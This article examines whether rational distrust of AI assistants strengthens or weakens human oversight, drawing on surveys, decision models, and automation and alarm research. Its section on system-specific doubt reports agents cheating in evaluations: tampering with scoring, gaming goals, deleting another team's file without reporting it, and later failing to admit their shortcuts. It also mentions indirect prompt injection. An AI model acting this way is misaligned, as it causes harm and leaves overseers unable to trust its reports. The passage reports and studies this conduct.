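# Rational distrust of AI assistants and its effect on human oversight

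## What it means to distrust an AI assistant rationally

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose AI system that answers questions, drafts text or code, or carries out tasks for a user. People have adopted assistants quickly. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 51% of respondents now use one each week in the six countries that the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, has surveyed every year since 2024. But assistants make mistakes, and the companies that build them have interests of their own. Someone who knows this has good reason to practise rational discounting, the habit of giving an assistant's output less weight than it would otherwise deserve.

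Rationally distrusting an AI assistant is ordinary prudence for a single user, but the effects are harder to predict when millions of people do it. They might catch more errors and press makers to fix them. They might also reject good output along with bad, or get so used to errors that nobody reports the ones that matter. People disagree about whether widespread distrust strengthens or weakens human oversight of AI, partly because they use the word "trust" to mean several things at once.

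### Trust, reliance, checking and oversight

Trust in an AI assistant is the expectation that its output will be good enough to use. Reliance means acting on an output, whatever the user thinks of it. An office worker with ten minutes left before a deadline may think poorly of an assistant and still paste in its figures, while a colleague who thinks highly of the same assistant may recalculate every figure because the firm requires it. Checking, or verification, is the effort a user spends to find out whether an output is correct before relying on it. An error does damage only when somebody relies on it, so a poll about trust gives at best indirect evidence about harm.

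Philosophers tend to use "trust" in a more demanding sense. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out the usual distinction. Relying on someone means predicting their behaviour from their past performance without considering their motives, while trusting them means expecting something of their motives or commitments, and so being open to betrayal. A third attitude, confidence, rests on outside rules. For example, a patient may know nothing about a surgeon's motives and still feel safe, because professional standards and the law constrain what surgeons do.

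Some philosophers conclude that trusting a machine is a category error, since a machine has no motives or commitments. Manzini and colleagues accept that an assistant cannot truly betray anyone. They still use the word "trust" because assistants are opaque and unpredictable enough to leave users exposed, much as trust does, and because the people who build assistants do have motives. For most questions about oversight, trust can simply mean expecting the output to be good enough. But the developers' motives are also important, and they are one of the two grounds for doubt discussed below.

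Human oversight is people's ability to notice that an AI system is going wrong and to correct or stop it. It differs from checking mostly in scale. A lawyer who finds an invented court case in a draft and deletes it protects one brief. The assistant may well invent a similar case for the next lawyer, and it will keep doing so until someone with the power to make its developer act collects the instances and sees the pattern. Oversight can also be strong where few individuals check anything. Hardly any diners test their food for bacteria, but they are fairly safe because inspectors do.

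Manzini and colleagues ask for evidence at three levels: the design of the assistant, the practices of the company, and governance by outside bodies acting as "custodians of public trust". They argue that good design is not enough on its own, partly because makers cannot foresee every use and some risks appear only once an assistant is widely used. Evidence from all three levels would reduce, but not eliminate, what a user has to take on trust. They describe such evidence as a signal of trustworthiness rather than proof.

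### Error and interest

Manzini and colleagues argue that an assistant deserves trust if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with the user's values and interests. The maker therefore needs the competence to build a capable assistant, and the competence, motives and commitments to build one that serves the user. Trust can be misplaced in two broad ways, since the assistant may fail at the task or the maker may want something the user does not.

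The more familiar reason to distrust an assistant is that it makes errors. Manzini and colleagues point out that conversational systems tend to produce believable text even when it is false or nonsensical, and that marketing can inflate what users expect. They worry most about high-risk tasks in which the user has no expertise, such as managing money, because the user may not know enough to challenge a bad recommendation. They also describe a medical assistant whose maker has trained it further on posts from a forum where laypeople discuss their ailments. Its advice may be compelling but unsafe. They class this as a failure of alignment because the assistant has drifted from its maker's goals, but to the user it looks like ordinary error, since the maker intended the advice to be good.

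The second ground for distrust is that an assistant can work as designed and still put its maker's interests ahead of the user's. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who trusts an assistant like a friend to book holidays that suit the user's tastes, when its maker has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for preferential treatment. The hotel exists and the price is accurate, so checking the stated facts won't reveal the bias. To detect it, the user would have to know which hotels the assistant passed over and why, which is the kind of information that makers have and users don't.

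Slant is also more consistent than error. Some of an assistant's honest mistakes about hotels will happen to favour the traveller, but a paid preference always skews its advice the same way. Asking the same assistant again won't correct for this, although asking a rival maker's assistant might. A user who allows only for error will therefore trust the assistant too much wherever its maker has something to sell.

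Either kind of doubt is rational if the user's evidence supports it. Manzini and colleagues count trust as justified when it is well founded given the evidence presented, so trust can be reasonable and still misplaced. The same must hold for distrust. Someone who last used a much weaker version of an assistant may have good reasons to doubt the current one and still be wrong. A person who refuses a sound assistant gives up help with study, work or long-term decisions, and Manzini and colleagues expect such refusal to be more common among older people and among communities that earlier technologies left worse off.

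### When checking pays

A user with an output on the screen has three options: accept it, check it first, or do without it. A small model is enough to compare them. Let V be the value of using a correct output, L the loss from relying on a wrong one, q the probability that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, and c the cost of the check. Set the value of doing without the output at zero, and assume that a user who finds an error simply drops the output. The expected payoffs are then:

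- Accept: (1 − q)V − qL
- Check: (1 − q)V − q(1 − d)L − c
- Do without: 0

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves qdL − c. Checking therefore beats accepting when q × d × L is greater than c. The value of a correct output drops out of this comparison, because the user collects it either way. (This assumes that checks never reject a correct output. If they sometimes do, checking is worth less.)

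Suppose a check costs 5 and finds 60% of errors, and relying on a wrong output costs 200. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a check prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6, which is more than it costs, so checking is worthwhile. If 2% are wrong, it prevents an expected loss of only 2.4, so checking is not worthwhile. The break-even error rate is c/(dL), where c is the cost of a check, d is the share of errors it finds, and L is the loss from relying on a wrong output. In this example, it is about 4.2%.

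Whether to use the assistant at all depends on V as well. With V at 30, each of the three options is best somewhere:

| Error probability | Accept | Check | Do without | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.4 | 22.8 | 0 | Accept |
| 5% | 18.5 | 19.5 | 0 | Check |
| 20% | −16 | 3 | 0 | Check |
| 30% | −39 | −8 | 0 | Do without |

The first row matters most for oversight. This user knows that one output in fifty is wrong, and so values accepting an output at 25.4 rather than 30. The doubt is justified, but the user still does not check, because checking would lose more value than it saves. A person can therefore rationally doubt an output and leave it unexamined, and an observer would find this behaviour hard to distinguish from blind faith.

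The other quantities affect the best choice at least as much as q does. If a wrong output would cost 2,000, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.4%, so it makes sense for the same person to check a drug dose but accept a restaurant recommendation unchecked. A user who is bad at finding errors, such as a novice reading investment advice, might have a d of 0.1. Checking then beats accepting only when more than a quarter of outputs are wrong, and at that point both are worse than not using the assistant. Checking is therefore never the novice's best choice, and a rational novice with growing doubts would go straight from accepting outputs to giving up the assistant.

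Rational distrust depends on q, the chance that a particular output is wrong given what the user can see. An assistant with an average error rate of 2% may be nearly perfect on common questions and wrong a fifth of the time on obscure ones. A sensible user would check the obscure answers and accept the rest without checking, if they can tell which are which. The value of q can also change, because developers can respond to how closely users check.

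In the model, L is the loss to the user, but other people often bear part of the damage. Suppose each wrong output causes a loss of 200 to the user and 100 to someone else. At an error rate of 3%, the user gains 3.6 from checking, which is less than the cost of 5. The gain to everyone together is 5.4, so a careful and well-informed user skips a check that would have been worth making overall.

Slanted advice can make the same gap larger. Suppose one holiday booking in ten is slanted and costs the traveller an extra 20. Even with a 60% chance of spotting the slant, a check is worth only 1.2 to the traveller, who will reasonably skip it. Over a million bookings, the overpayment comes to 2 million. An investigation by a regulator would cost little by comparison, and individual travellers cannot replace it by acting sensibly.

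### Doubt should vary by system

The available measurements suggest that q differs between AI products, though people often talk about whether to trust "AI" as a whole. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents (assistants that take a series of actions without step-by-step instruction) cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models.

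*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

The share of runs in which a model cheated ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The maker's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, and a user who formed a fair opinion of one version could be badly wrong about the next. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, while Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%.

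Suppose, for illustration, that these rates were the q in the example above. The user should then accept GPT-6.2 Astra's work unchecked, check Gemini 4 Neon's, and do without Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5's rate would be just under the break-even point of 4.2%. But Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for that rate, which includes the break-even point, so even a user who had read the results closely could not be sure whether checking was worthwhile.

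Models also rank differently depending on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. On Gray Swan's tracker, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another recent Google model, has a cheating rate of 18.6% and scores 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulative design). The dark patterns score is more relevant to the maker's interest than to competence. Gray Swan has its own interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

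*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus in the institute's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model. These are older models on a different kind of task, so the rates are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's.

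When the testers later asked about the shortcuts, most of the models did not acknowledge having done anything wrong, which is more telling for oversight than the shortcuts themselves. An undisclosed shortcut that reaches the visible goal is close to a silent error, one that no failed test, warning or visible fault reveals. In the model's notation, d is low in the same cases where q is worrying.

The behaviour also occurs outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. However, we cannot calculate a value of q from these cases without knowing how many tasks went as the user intended.

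Cheating rates are also no substitute for rates of factual error. An agent that never games a task may still get a date or a dosage wrong, and a model that cuts corners in a software environment may be accurate about history. Someone who mainly asks questions needs to know how often the answers are false on the subjects they ask about, which Gray Swan's cheating test wasn't designed to measure.

### How much the public doubts

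Despite all this, polls from 2026 suggest that most people who use assistants trust the answers. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* draws on a survey in nine countries. Simon, one of its co-authors, reports that about three-quarters of users trusted what AI told them, with little difference between factual questions (75%), advice (76%) and news (72%). Few users said that they distrusted it. In the wider public, many people had no clear or strong view on whether AI output is trustworthy.

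These answers come from people who chose to use an assistant for the purpose in question, and people who expect bad answers presumably ask less often. Trust is lower in wider groups. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covered six countries, 29% of all respondents said that they trusted ChatGPT, and 50% of those who had come across AI-written answers in search results trusted them. Low trust does not amount to distrust, however. Most lesser-known brands scored below 10%, which the institute attributed mainly to people not having heard of them, and in every country but the UK more people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it.

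Trust in AI for news is particularly hard to measure. Simon reports a figure of 72%, while The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites 44% among active users, from another Reuters Institute publication, the *Digital News Report 2026*. The surveys cover different countries and perhaps word the question differently, but a gap of 28 points is a reason not to rely heavily on any single number.

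Simon reports that 64% of users chose the convenience of a faster and easier answer as a reason for using assistants, and 56% chose the ease of asking in ordinary language. Only 21% said that they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. So most users do not think that AI is more reliable than other sources. They seem to find it good enough and much less trouble, which is roughly the situation of the user in the first row of the table.

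The same survey offers some sign of rational discounting. According to reading notes on the report at fg-zettelkasten (2026), people who scored higher on a test of AI literacy were slightly less inclined to use and trust AI, after controlling for how many AI products they had heard of. Knowledge of AI's limitations drove the difference. The effect is small, and it cannot show whether the better-informed people doubted the right answers.

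Americans are far more suspicious of the companies. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) brings together several polls published in June. In CNN's, 69% said they had little or no trust in AI companies to act in their users' best interests, which is doubt on the second ground, the maker's interest. Meanwhile, 49% of adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% said they used one daily. Among Americans who consult AI about their health at least monthly, 56% told KFF, a health policy organisation, that they were confident they could tell true information from false, so in effect they believe their own d is high.

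The 75% and 69% figures are not directly comparable because the polls cover different populations and ask different questions. Still, many people seem to distrust an assistant's maker but accept the assistant's answers. This is coherent if they think the maker's interests rarely bear on what they ask about, but less so for tasks like booking a holiday, where the maker may have a commercial interest.

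Pew found that 67% of Americans were also sceptical that the US government, which might check AI on their behalf, would regulate it effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. ABC News suggests that the change of president may explain these opposite shifts. If so, part of this doubt has little to do with how well anyone oversees AI.

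## The case that distrust strengthens oversight

Most people who use AI assistants accept the answers. Some argue that this is dangerous because people stop checking what they trust, and so miss an error that follows a long run of good work. People who doubt an assistant keep checking, so they can notice a fault and step in. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein applies this idea to current assistants, arguing that users learn from a run of correct answers that checking is unnecessary, so better reliability can leave them less likely to catch the errors that remain. Stein offers no new data and credits ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM as co-writers, but the idea has a long history in research on automation.

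The view does not depend on people being lazy. As an assistant improves, more of its outputs fall below the error rate at which checking pays, and a sensible user stops checking them. But then few people are in a position to notice if the assistant suddenly gets worse, or if it makes rare errors that hurt somebody other than the user. Someone who overestimates the error rate goes on checking. That wastes some of their own time, but other people benefit from the errors they find. (Some game-theoretic models add that close monitoring by users gives makers a reason to behave well.)

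### Complacency

Aviation researchers define complacency as a lack of vigilance based on an unjustified belief that the system is working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the operators had to catch themselves.

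For some operators, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the operators with constant automation were much worse at noticing its failures than those with variable automation.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an earlier version with 24 people in more detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The routine caught 14 of them at its high setting (87.5%) and 9 at its low setting (56.25%), leaving 2 or 7 for the operator. After the fourth block, operators with variable automation were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions left to them, while the detection rate of those with constant automation stayed low. The researchers then switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant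 group improved but never caught up with the variable group.

This is good evidence that people stop watching steady automation. It is weaker evidence that errors keep them alert, because in the 1992 version the level of reliability made no significant difference. Operators whose routine missed 7 malfunctions in 16 did not watch it noticeably better than operators whose routine missed 2. The researchers had expected consistency to matter, drawing on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that the view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. But the comparison between high and low reliability had only about six people on each side, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

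Knowing in general that the automation made mistakes was not enough to prevent complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues had told the operators that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but had also told them to concentrate on tracking and fuel. In the 1993 experiments, operators who only had to monitor did so very well, whatever the automation's reliability. So complacency seems to arise when supervision competes with other work, as it does for most people who use an assistant in their jobs.

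### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua directly tested whether people work harder with a worse tool. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform, each with at least a year's experience. He asked each to review 44 applications for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew which decisions were correct. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

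Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. He gave one group no AI and truthfully told the other three that their AI tool's recommendations had been correct in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases. Every recruiter judged four applications alone and then eight more with the assigned help, learning after each one whether the decision was right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which recruiters judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

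The table's figure for each tool is the average for recruiters without AI plus the tool's estimated effect. The ten-point score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

| AI tool | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Ten-point score | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% correct | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
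| 85% correct | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% correct | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also made slightly better decisions, but the evidence for this is weak. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be noise (p = 0.52). The gap on the ten-point score is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis controls for). The number of clicks, Dell'Acqua's second measure of effort, did not differ significantly.

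The phrase "falling asleep" also fits the data less well than it first seems to. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. The notable difference was with the 75% tool, which made recruiters take 50% longer than they would have alone. Perhaps they took their usual time to form a view and then more time to decide whether to believe the tool.

Most of the benefit of the worse tool went to more experienced recruiters. It raised their scores by 0.29 on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.12 for less experienced recruiters, though both estimates are imprecise. With the nearly perfect tool, the experienced recruiters gained less than the others. Dell'Acqua argues that they were more inclined to think for themselves, which helped when the tool was often wrong and hurt when it was almost always right.

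Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises the most damaging objection. Recruiters who used the 85% accurate tool were right only about 74% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its recommendations. Collins would remove recruiters from this task.

Because each decision had only two possible answers, the table can also be used to estimate how often overruling the tools helped. Per 100 applications, recruiters with the 85% tool overruled it about 26 times, correcting about 8 errors and introducing about 18. Recruiters with the 75% tool overruled it about 47 times, correcting about 24 errors and introducing about 23. The figure of 24 is hard to believe, because it would mean that people who were right 72% of the time on their own caught nearly every error the tool made. Still, the pattern suggests that recruiters with the worse tool caught more of its errors but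 also rejected more of its correct advice.

Collins also notes that the descriptions of the tools differed in wording as well as numbers. Recruiters read that the 85% tool had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% tool had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The wording alone might have changed how recruiters behaved. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

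The experiment predates current assistants. The 75% and 85% tools were prediction algorithms that software engineers had written for a study published in 2020, and the algorithms could not explain a recommendation or answer questions about it. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, where Dell'Acqua is a postdoctoral fellow, has since revisited the study and called it foundational for an era of AI agents, but did not replicate it. A convincing follow-up would give people a current assistant and vary only its error rate, keeping the description of the assistant the same.

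### Why an employer might prefer a worse AI

The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans put the argument into an economic model in 2020. In the model, an organisation decides how good its AI should be and whether the AI or an employee has the final say. Miller (2020) explains that a better AI can leave the organisation worse off, because the employee may respond by making less effort. The organisation may even want to leave decisions to a person when the AI would decide better, because people with authority put more effort into gathering information.

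Athey and her co-authors describe two arrangements in which an AI's flaws are useful. In the first, which they call unreliable AI, the AI is in charge but makes bad decisions often enough to keep its human colleagues alert. In the second, which they call antagonistic AI, the employee keeps the final say, and the organisation chooses an AI whose recommendations the employee will dislike. An employee who would be unhappy with the default outcome has a reason to do the work needed to change it.

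Miller's example of antagonistic AI also shows a weakness in the argument. Suppose hiring managers prefer candidates who look like them, and their employer introduces an unbiased AI. The managers may now read every application carefully, but to find arguments for the candidates they already favoured, so their extra effort does not make the hiring fairer. An overseer who distrusts a system because it threatens their preferences may be very alert and still miss the errors that matter to anyone else.

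A related model in Dell'Acqua's paper comes closest to a proof that distrust helps. A recruiter has to accept or reject a candidate, and a correct decision is worth 1. The recruiter can follow the machine's signal or make an effort that always reveals the right answer but reduces the payoff by C, which is less than ½. Effort therefore has a guaranteed payoff of 1 − C. Following the machine has an expected payoff equal to the probability that it is right, so the recruiter makes the effort only when that probability is below 1 − C.

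Let C be 0.2. If the machine's signal is 70% likely to be right, the recruiter does better by making the effort, for a payoff of 0.8, and always decides correctly. If the signal is 90% likely to be right, the recruiter follows it and is wrong one time in ten, so the better signal leads to worse decisions. But if the recruiter believes that the 90% signal is only 75% likely to be right, the recruiter makes the effort and avoids these errors. Dell'Acqua proves that in this model underrating the machine never makes decisions less accurate and sometimes makes them more accurate.

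The result depends on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth. As Dell'Acqua says, this rules out cases in which the machine is more accurate than the person. His own recruiters were in that position, since they were right 72% of the time without help and the tool was 85% accurate. Accuracy is also only part of the recruiter's payoff, which is 0.8 with the unnecessary effort and would have been 0.9 with trust in the machine. The extra doubt is worthwhile overall only if the harm a wrong decision does to other people is greater than 1, the value of a correct decision to the recruiter. That may well be true in medicine or law, where most of the harm falls on patients and clients.

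### Distrust as a stance of its own

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, not more trust. It is a mistake to trust people or institutions that do not deserve it, so a general campaign to raise trust could do harm. Her argument supports users' distrust of an AI assistant only when the assistant is unreliable.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, go further and distinguish distrust from low trust. They define trust as willingness to rely on an AI, and distrust as hesitance to rely on it, marked by scepticism, wariness and vigilance. A person with little trust may not use the assistant. A person can also have high trust and high distrust, using the assistant freely while double-checking its output. This is the most attractive form of the view, because the user keeps the benefits of the assistant and stays alert to its errors.

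Peters and Scharlau then tested whether encouraging distrust helps people who receive bad advice. They ran four experiments with 131 participants in total, using two tasks, each in a laboratory and online. In one task, people sorted geometric shapes into two types using rules they had to work out from examples. In the other, they judged whether a picture was a real photograph or AI-generated. Everyone first did the task alone, then returned on another day to do it with what they believed was AI advice. The researchers had constructed this advice themselves to control how often it was wrong. Its accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and then returned to 90%.

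The researchers told all participants beforehand that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes. They also told half of them that some errors might be obvious to a human and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and asked them to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. If distrust protects people, this group should have suffered less from the wrong advice.

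The distrust instruction did not help. Peters and Scharlau scored how well people could tell the two categories apart. The average score was 0.95 without advice and 1.83 with it. Advice raised the score by 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the distrust group. The distrust group gained less from correct advice, and this difference was small but statistically credible. It did slightly better when the advice was wrong, but that difference could not be distinguished from zero. Participants accepted 44% of the wrong advice after the distrust instruction and 46% after the neutral one. Only one of the four experiments, the shapes task in the laboratory, showed the expected benefit.

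This counts against warnings more than against distrust itself. The instruction came once, before a session of 216 judgements, and the two groups ended up reporting similar levels of distrust. Peters and Scharlau compare the instruction to chatbot notices that the output may be wrong, and suspect that such notices may not work either. They also cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen did reduce over-reliance.

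People who reported more distrust of their own accord resisted wrong advice better (a correlation of 0.32) but gained less from correct advice (−0.26). The distrust may have caused both effects, but people who were already good at the task would have needed the advice less and had more reason to doubt it. Either way, the pattern resembles that of Dell'Acqua's recruiters, with some protection from errors and less benefit from good advice.

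The study provides little evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Participants who reported more trust strongly tended to report less distrust, and Peters and Scharlau say their results neither support nor contradict the idea. They asked only one question about each attitude, so some participants may have read the distrust question as the reverse of the trust question.

### When a worse tool leaves fewer errors

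A less reliable tool improves oversight only if people's extra effort catches more errors than the tool adds. In Dell'Acqua's experiment the two roughly cancelled out. Final decisions were wrong 24.6% of the time with the worse tool and 25.6% with the better one.

A numerical example shows what it takes to do better. Suppose a better tool makes 5 errors in 100 outputs, a worse tool makes 10, and a check finds an error 80% of the time. As in the earlier model, each check subtracts 5 from the total value, each correct output adds 30, and a user who finds an error drops the output. The last two columns give the total value of 100 outputs if each missed error subtracts 200 or 1,000.

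| Tool | Outputs checked | Errors left | Value if a miss costs 200 | Value if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 25 | 4 | 1,925 | −1,275 |
| Worse | 25 | 8 | 975 | −5,425 |
| Worse | 75 | 4 | 1,525 | −1,675 |
| Worse | 100 | 2 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Better | 100 | 1 | 2,150 | 1,350 |

A user who checks a quarter of the better tool's outputs leaves 4 errors. With the worse tool, the same user has to check three times as many outputs to leave only 4. If the worse tool alarms the user into checking everything, only 2 errors remain, which is safer. But if a missed error costs 200, the extra checking and the five lost correct outputs outweigh the two errors avoided. The worse tool is better overall only when a missed error costs more than about 263, as it does in the last column.

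The example assumes that users are good at finding errors. If a check finds only half of them, the worse tool leaves 5 errors even when the user checks everything, which is as many as the better tool leaves when nobody checks. The argument for a worse tool therefore fails wherever people catch half the errors or fewer. That is a serious possibility when, for example, people review long pieces of code written by AI agents.

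The best result in either column comes from the better tool with a user who checks everything. Distrust is most valuable when people stay wary of a tool that rarely fails, which the experiments suggest is difficult. The operators in the flight simulation knew that their automation could fail but still stopped watching it, and Peters and Scharlau's warning barely changed how people used the advice. An employer could exaggerate the tool's error rate, but employees would probably learn the true rate from experience. Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives and more engaging tasks as other ways to keep people attentive, but he tested neither.

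## The case that distrust weakens oversight

People who distrust a source may check what it tells them, or they may stop listening to it. Those who think widespread distrust weakens oversight expect many people to stop listening. An overseer who ignores a source's warnings will miss the true ones, and may even have good reason to ignore them if most of the earlier warnings were false.

Oversight also takes more than one suspicious person. Someone has to notice a problem and report it, and the people with the power to act have to believe the report, which general doubt makes less likely. And where AI systems produce more work than anyone can read, people need automated monitors to tell them where to look. Overseers who discount these monitors as heavily as everything else lose help that they can't replace by trying harder. (People who stop using an assistant also stop learning how it fails.)

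Most of the evidence comes from research on alarms in cockpits, control rooms and airports. Researchers in this field use the term "cry-wolf effect" for cases where people ignore a true alarm because earlier ones were false.

### Alarms and silence

An alarm system's silence indicates that it has detected no problem, and operators can trust its alarms and its silence to different degrees. Researchers call it "compliance" when an operator responds to an alarm as if the problem is real. They use "reliance" only for what operators do when no alarm sounds, which is to get on with other work without looking for problems.

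Alarms can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by staying silent when something is (a miss). *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes the original theory that each kind of error damages a different behaviour. Under this theory, false alarms make people respond to alarms more slowly or ignore them altogether. Misses make people uneasy when the alarm is silent, so they keep checking the raw data and neglect their other work.

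For a given detector, designers can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers typically choose a sensitive setting because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm. Most real alarm systems therefore produce many more false alarms than misses.

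### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate alarm is usually wrong when faults are rare. Suppose that 1% of cases are faulty, and that an alarm sounds for 90% of faulty cases and 5% of sound ones. In 10,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are true, or about 15%. The alarm is right about the large majority of cases, but there are so many sound cases that the 5% it wrongly flags far outnumber the faulty ones. Even experts find this hard to work out. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a study in which 48 physicians had to calculate how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. They got it right in 10% of cases when given probabilities, and in 46% when given counts like those in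 the table.

An alarm may still be very useful even if 85% of its flags are false. In this example, it narrows 10,000 cases down to 585 that contain 90 of the 100 faults, so a flagged case is about 15 times as likely to be faulty as an average one. Someone who judges the alarm only by how many of its flags are false will miss this.

But the reviewer may still be right to ignore an alarm. In the earlier example, a check costs 5 and finds 60% of faults, so the reviewer gains from checking an alarm only if a missed fault would cost them more than about 54. If a missed fault would cost the reviewer 40 and other people 960, a check is worth 3.7 to the reviewer but 92 to everyone together. By ignoring all 585 alarms, the reviewer saves 2,925 in effort and lets through 54 faults that checking would have found, at a total cost of 54,000.

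### False alarms compared with misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms or missed faults do more damage. They had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge showed a fault in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these caught every fault but raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

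In the table, sensitivity is a standard measure of how well people told faults from normal operation (higher is better).

| Alarm | Sensitivity | Seconds to respond to a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 |

Students whose alarm often gave false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no alarm. An alarm prone to misses did no clear harm by the same comparison. Students with frequent false alarms still agreed with 93% of true ones, but took 1.69 seconds to respond to them, compared with 0.41 seconds for students whose alarm was always right. Dixon and colleagues infer that they were double-checking the gauge. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms, so the extra checking did not protect them very well.

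False alarms also made the students trust the alarm less when it was silent. The alarm that gave false alarms never missed a fault, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. But during silence they steered worse than the students with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may convince people that the whole system is bad. If so, people also discount the system's reliable outputs. However, the groups had only about eight people each, and few real jobs involve a fault about once a minute.

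Wickens and Colcombe got a different result with student pilots, who did a steering task while an alert warned of possible collisions. Across two experiments, the alert stayed about 75% accurate, but the researchers changed its errors from equal numbers of false alarms and misses to four false alarms for every miss. The pilots responded less readily to the more sensitive alert, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but their steering and accuracy both improved. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that the extra false alarms were justified. The false alarm rate may explain the difference. Their more sensitive alert sounded in about half of the cases without a conflict, while Dixon and colleagues' alarm sounded in 80% of the trials without a fault.

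### When people can check the alarm

In the four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. In every condition, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 81%, which changed the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%.

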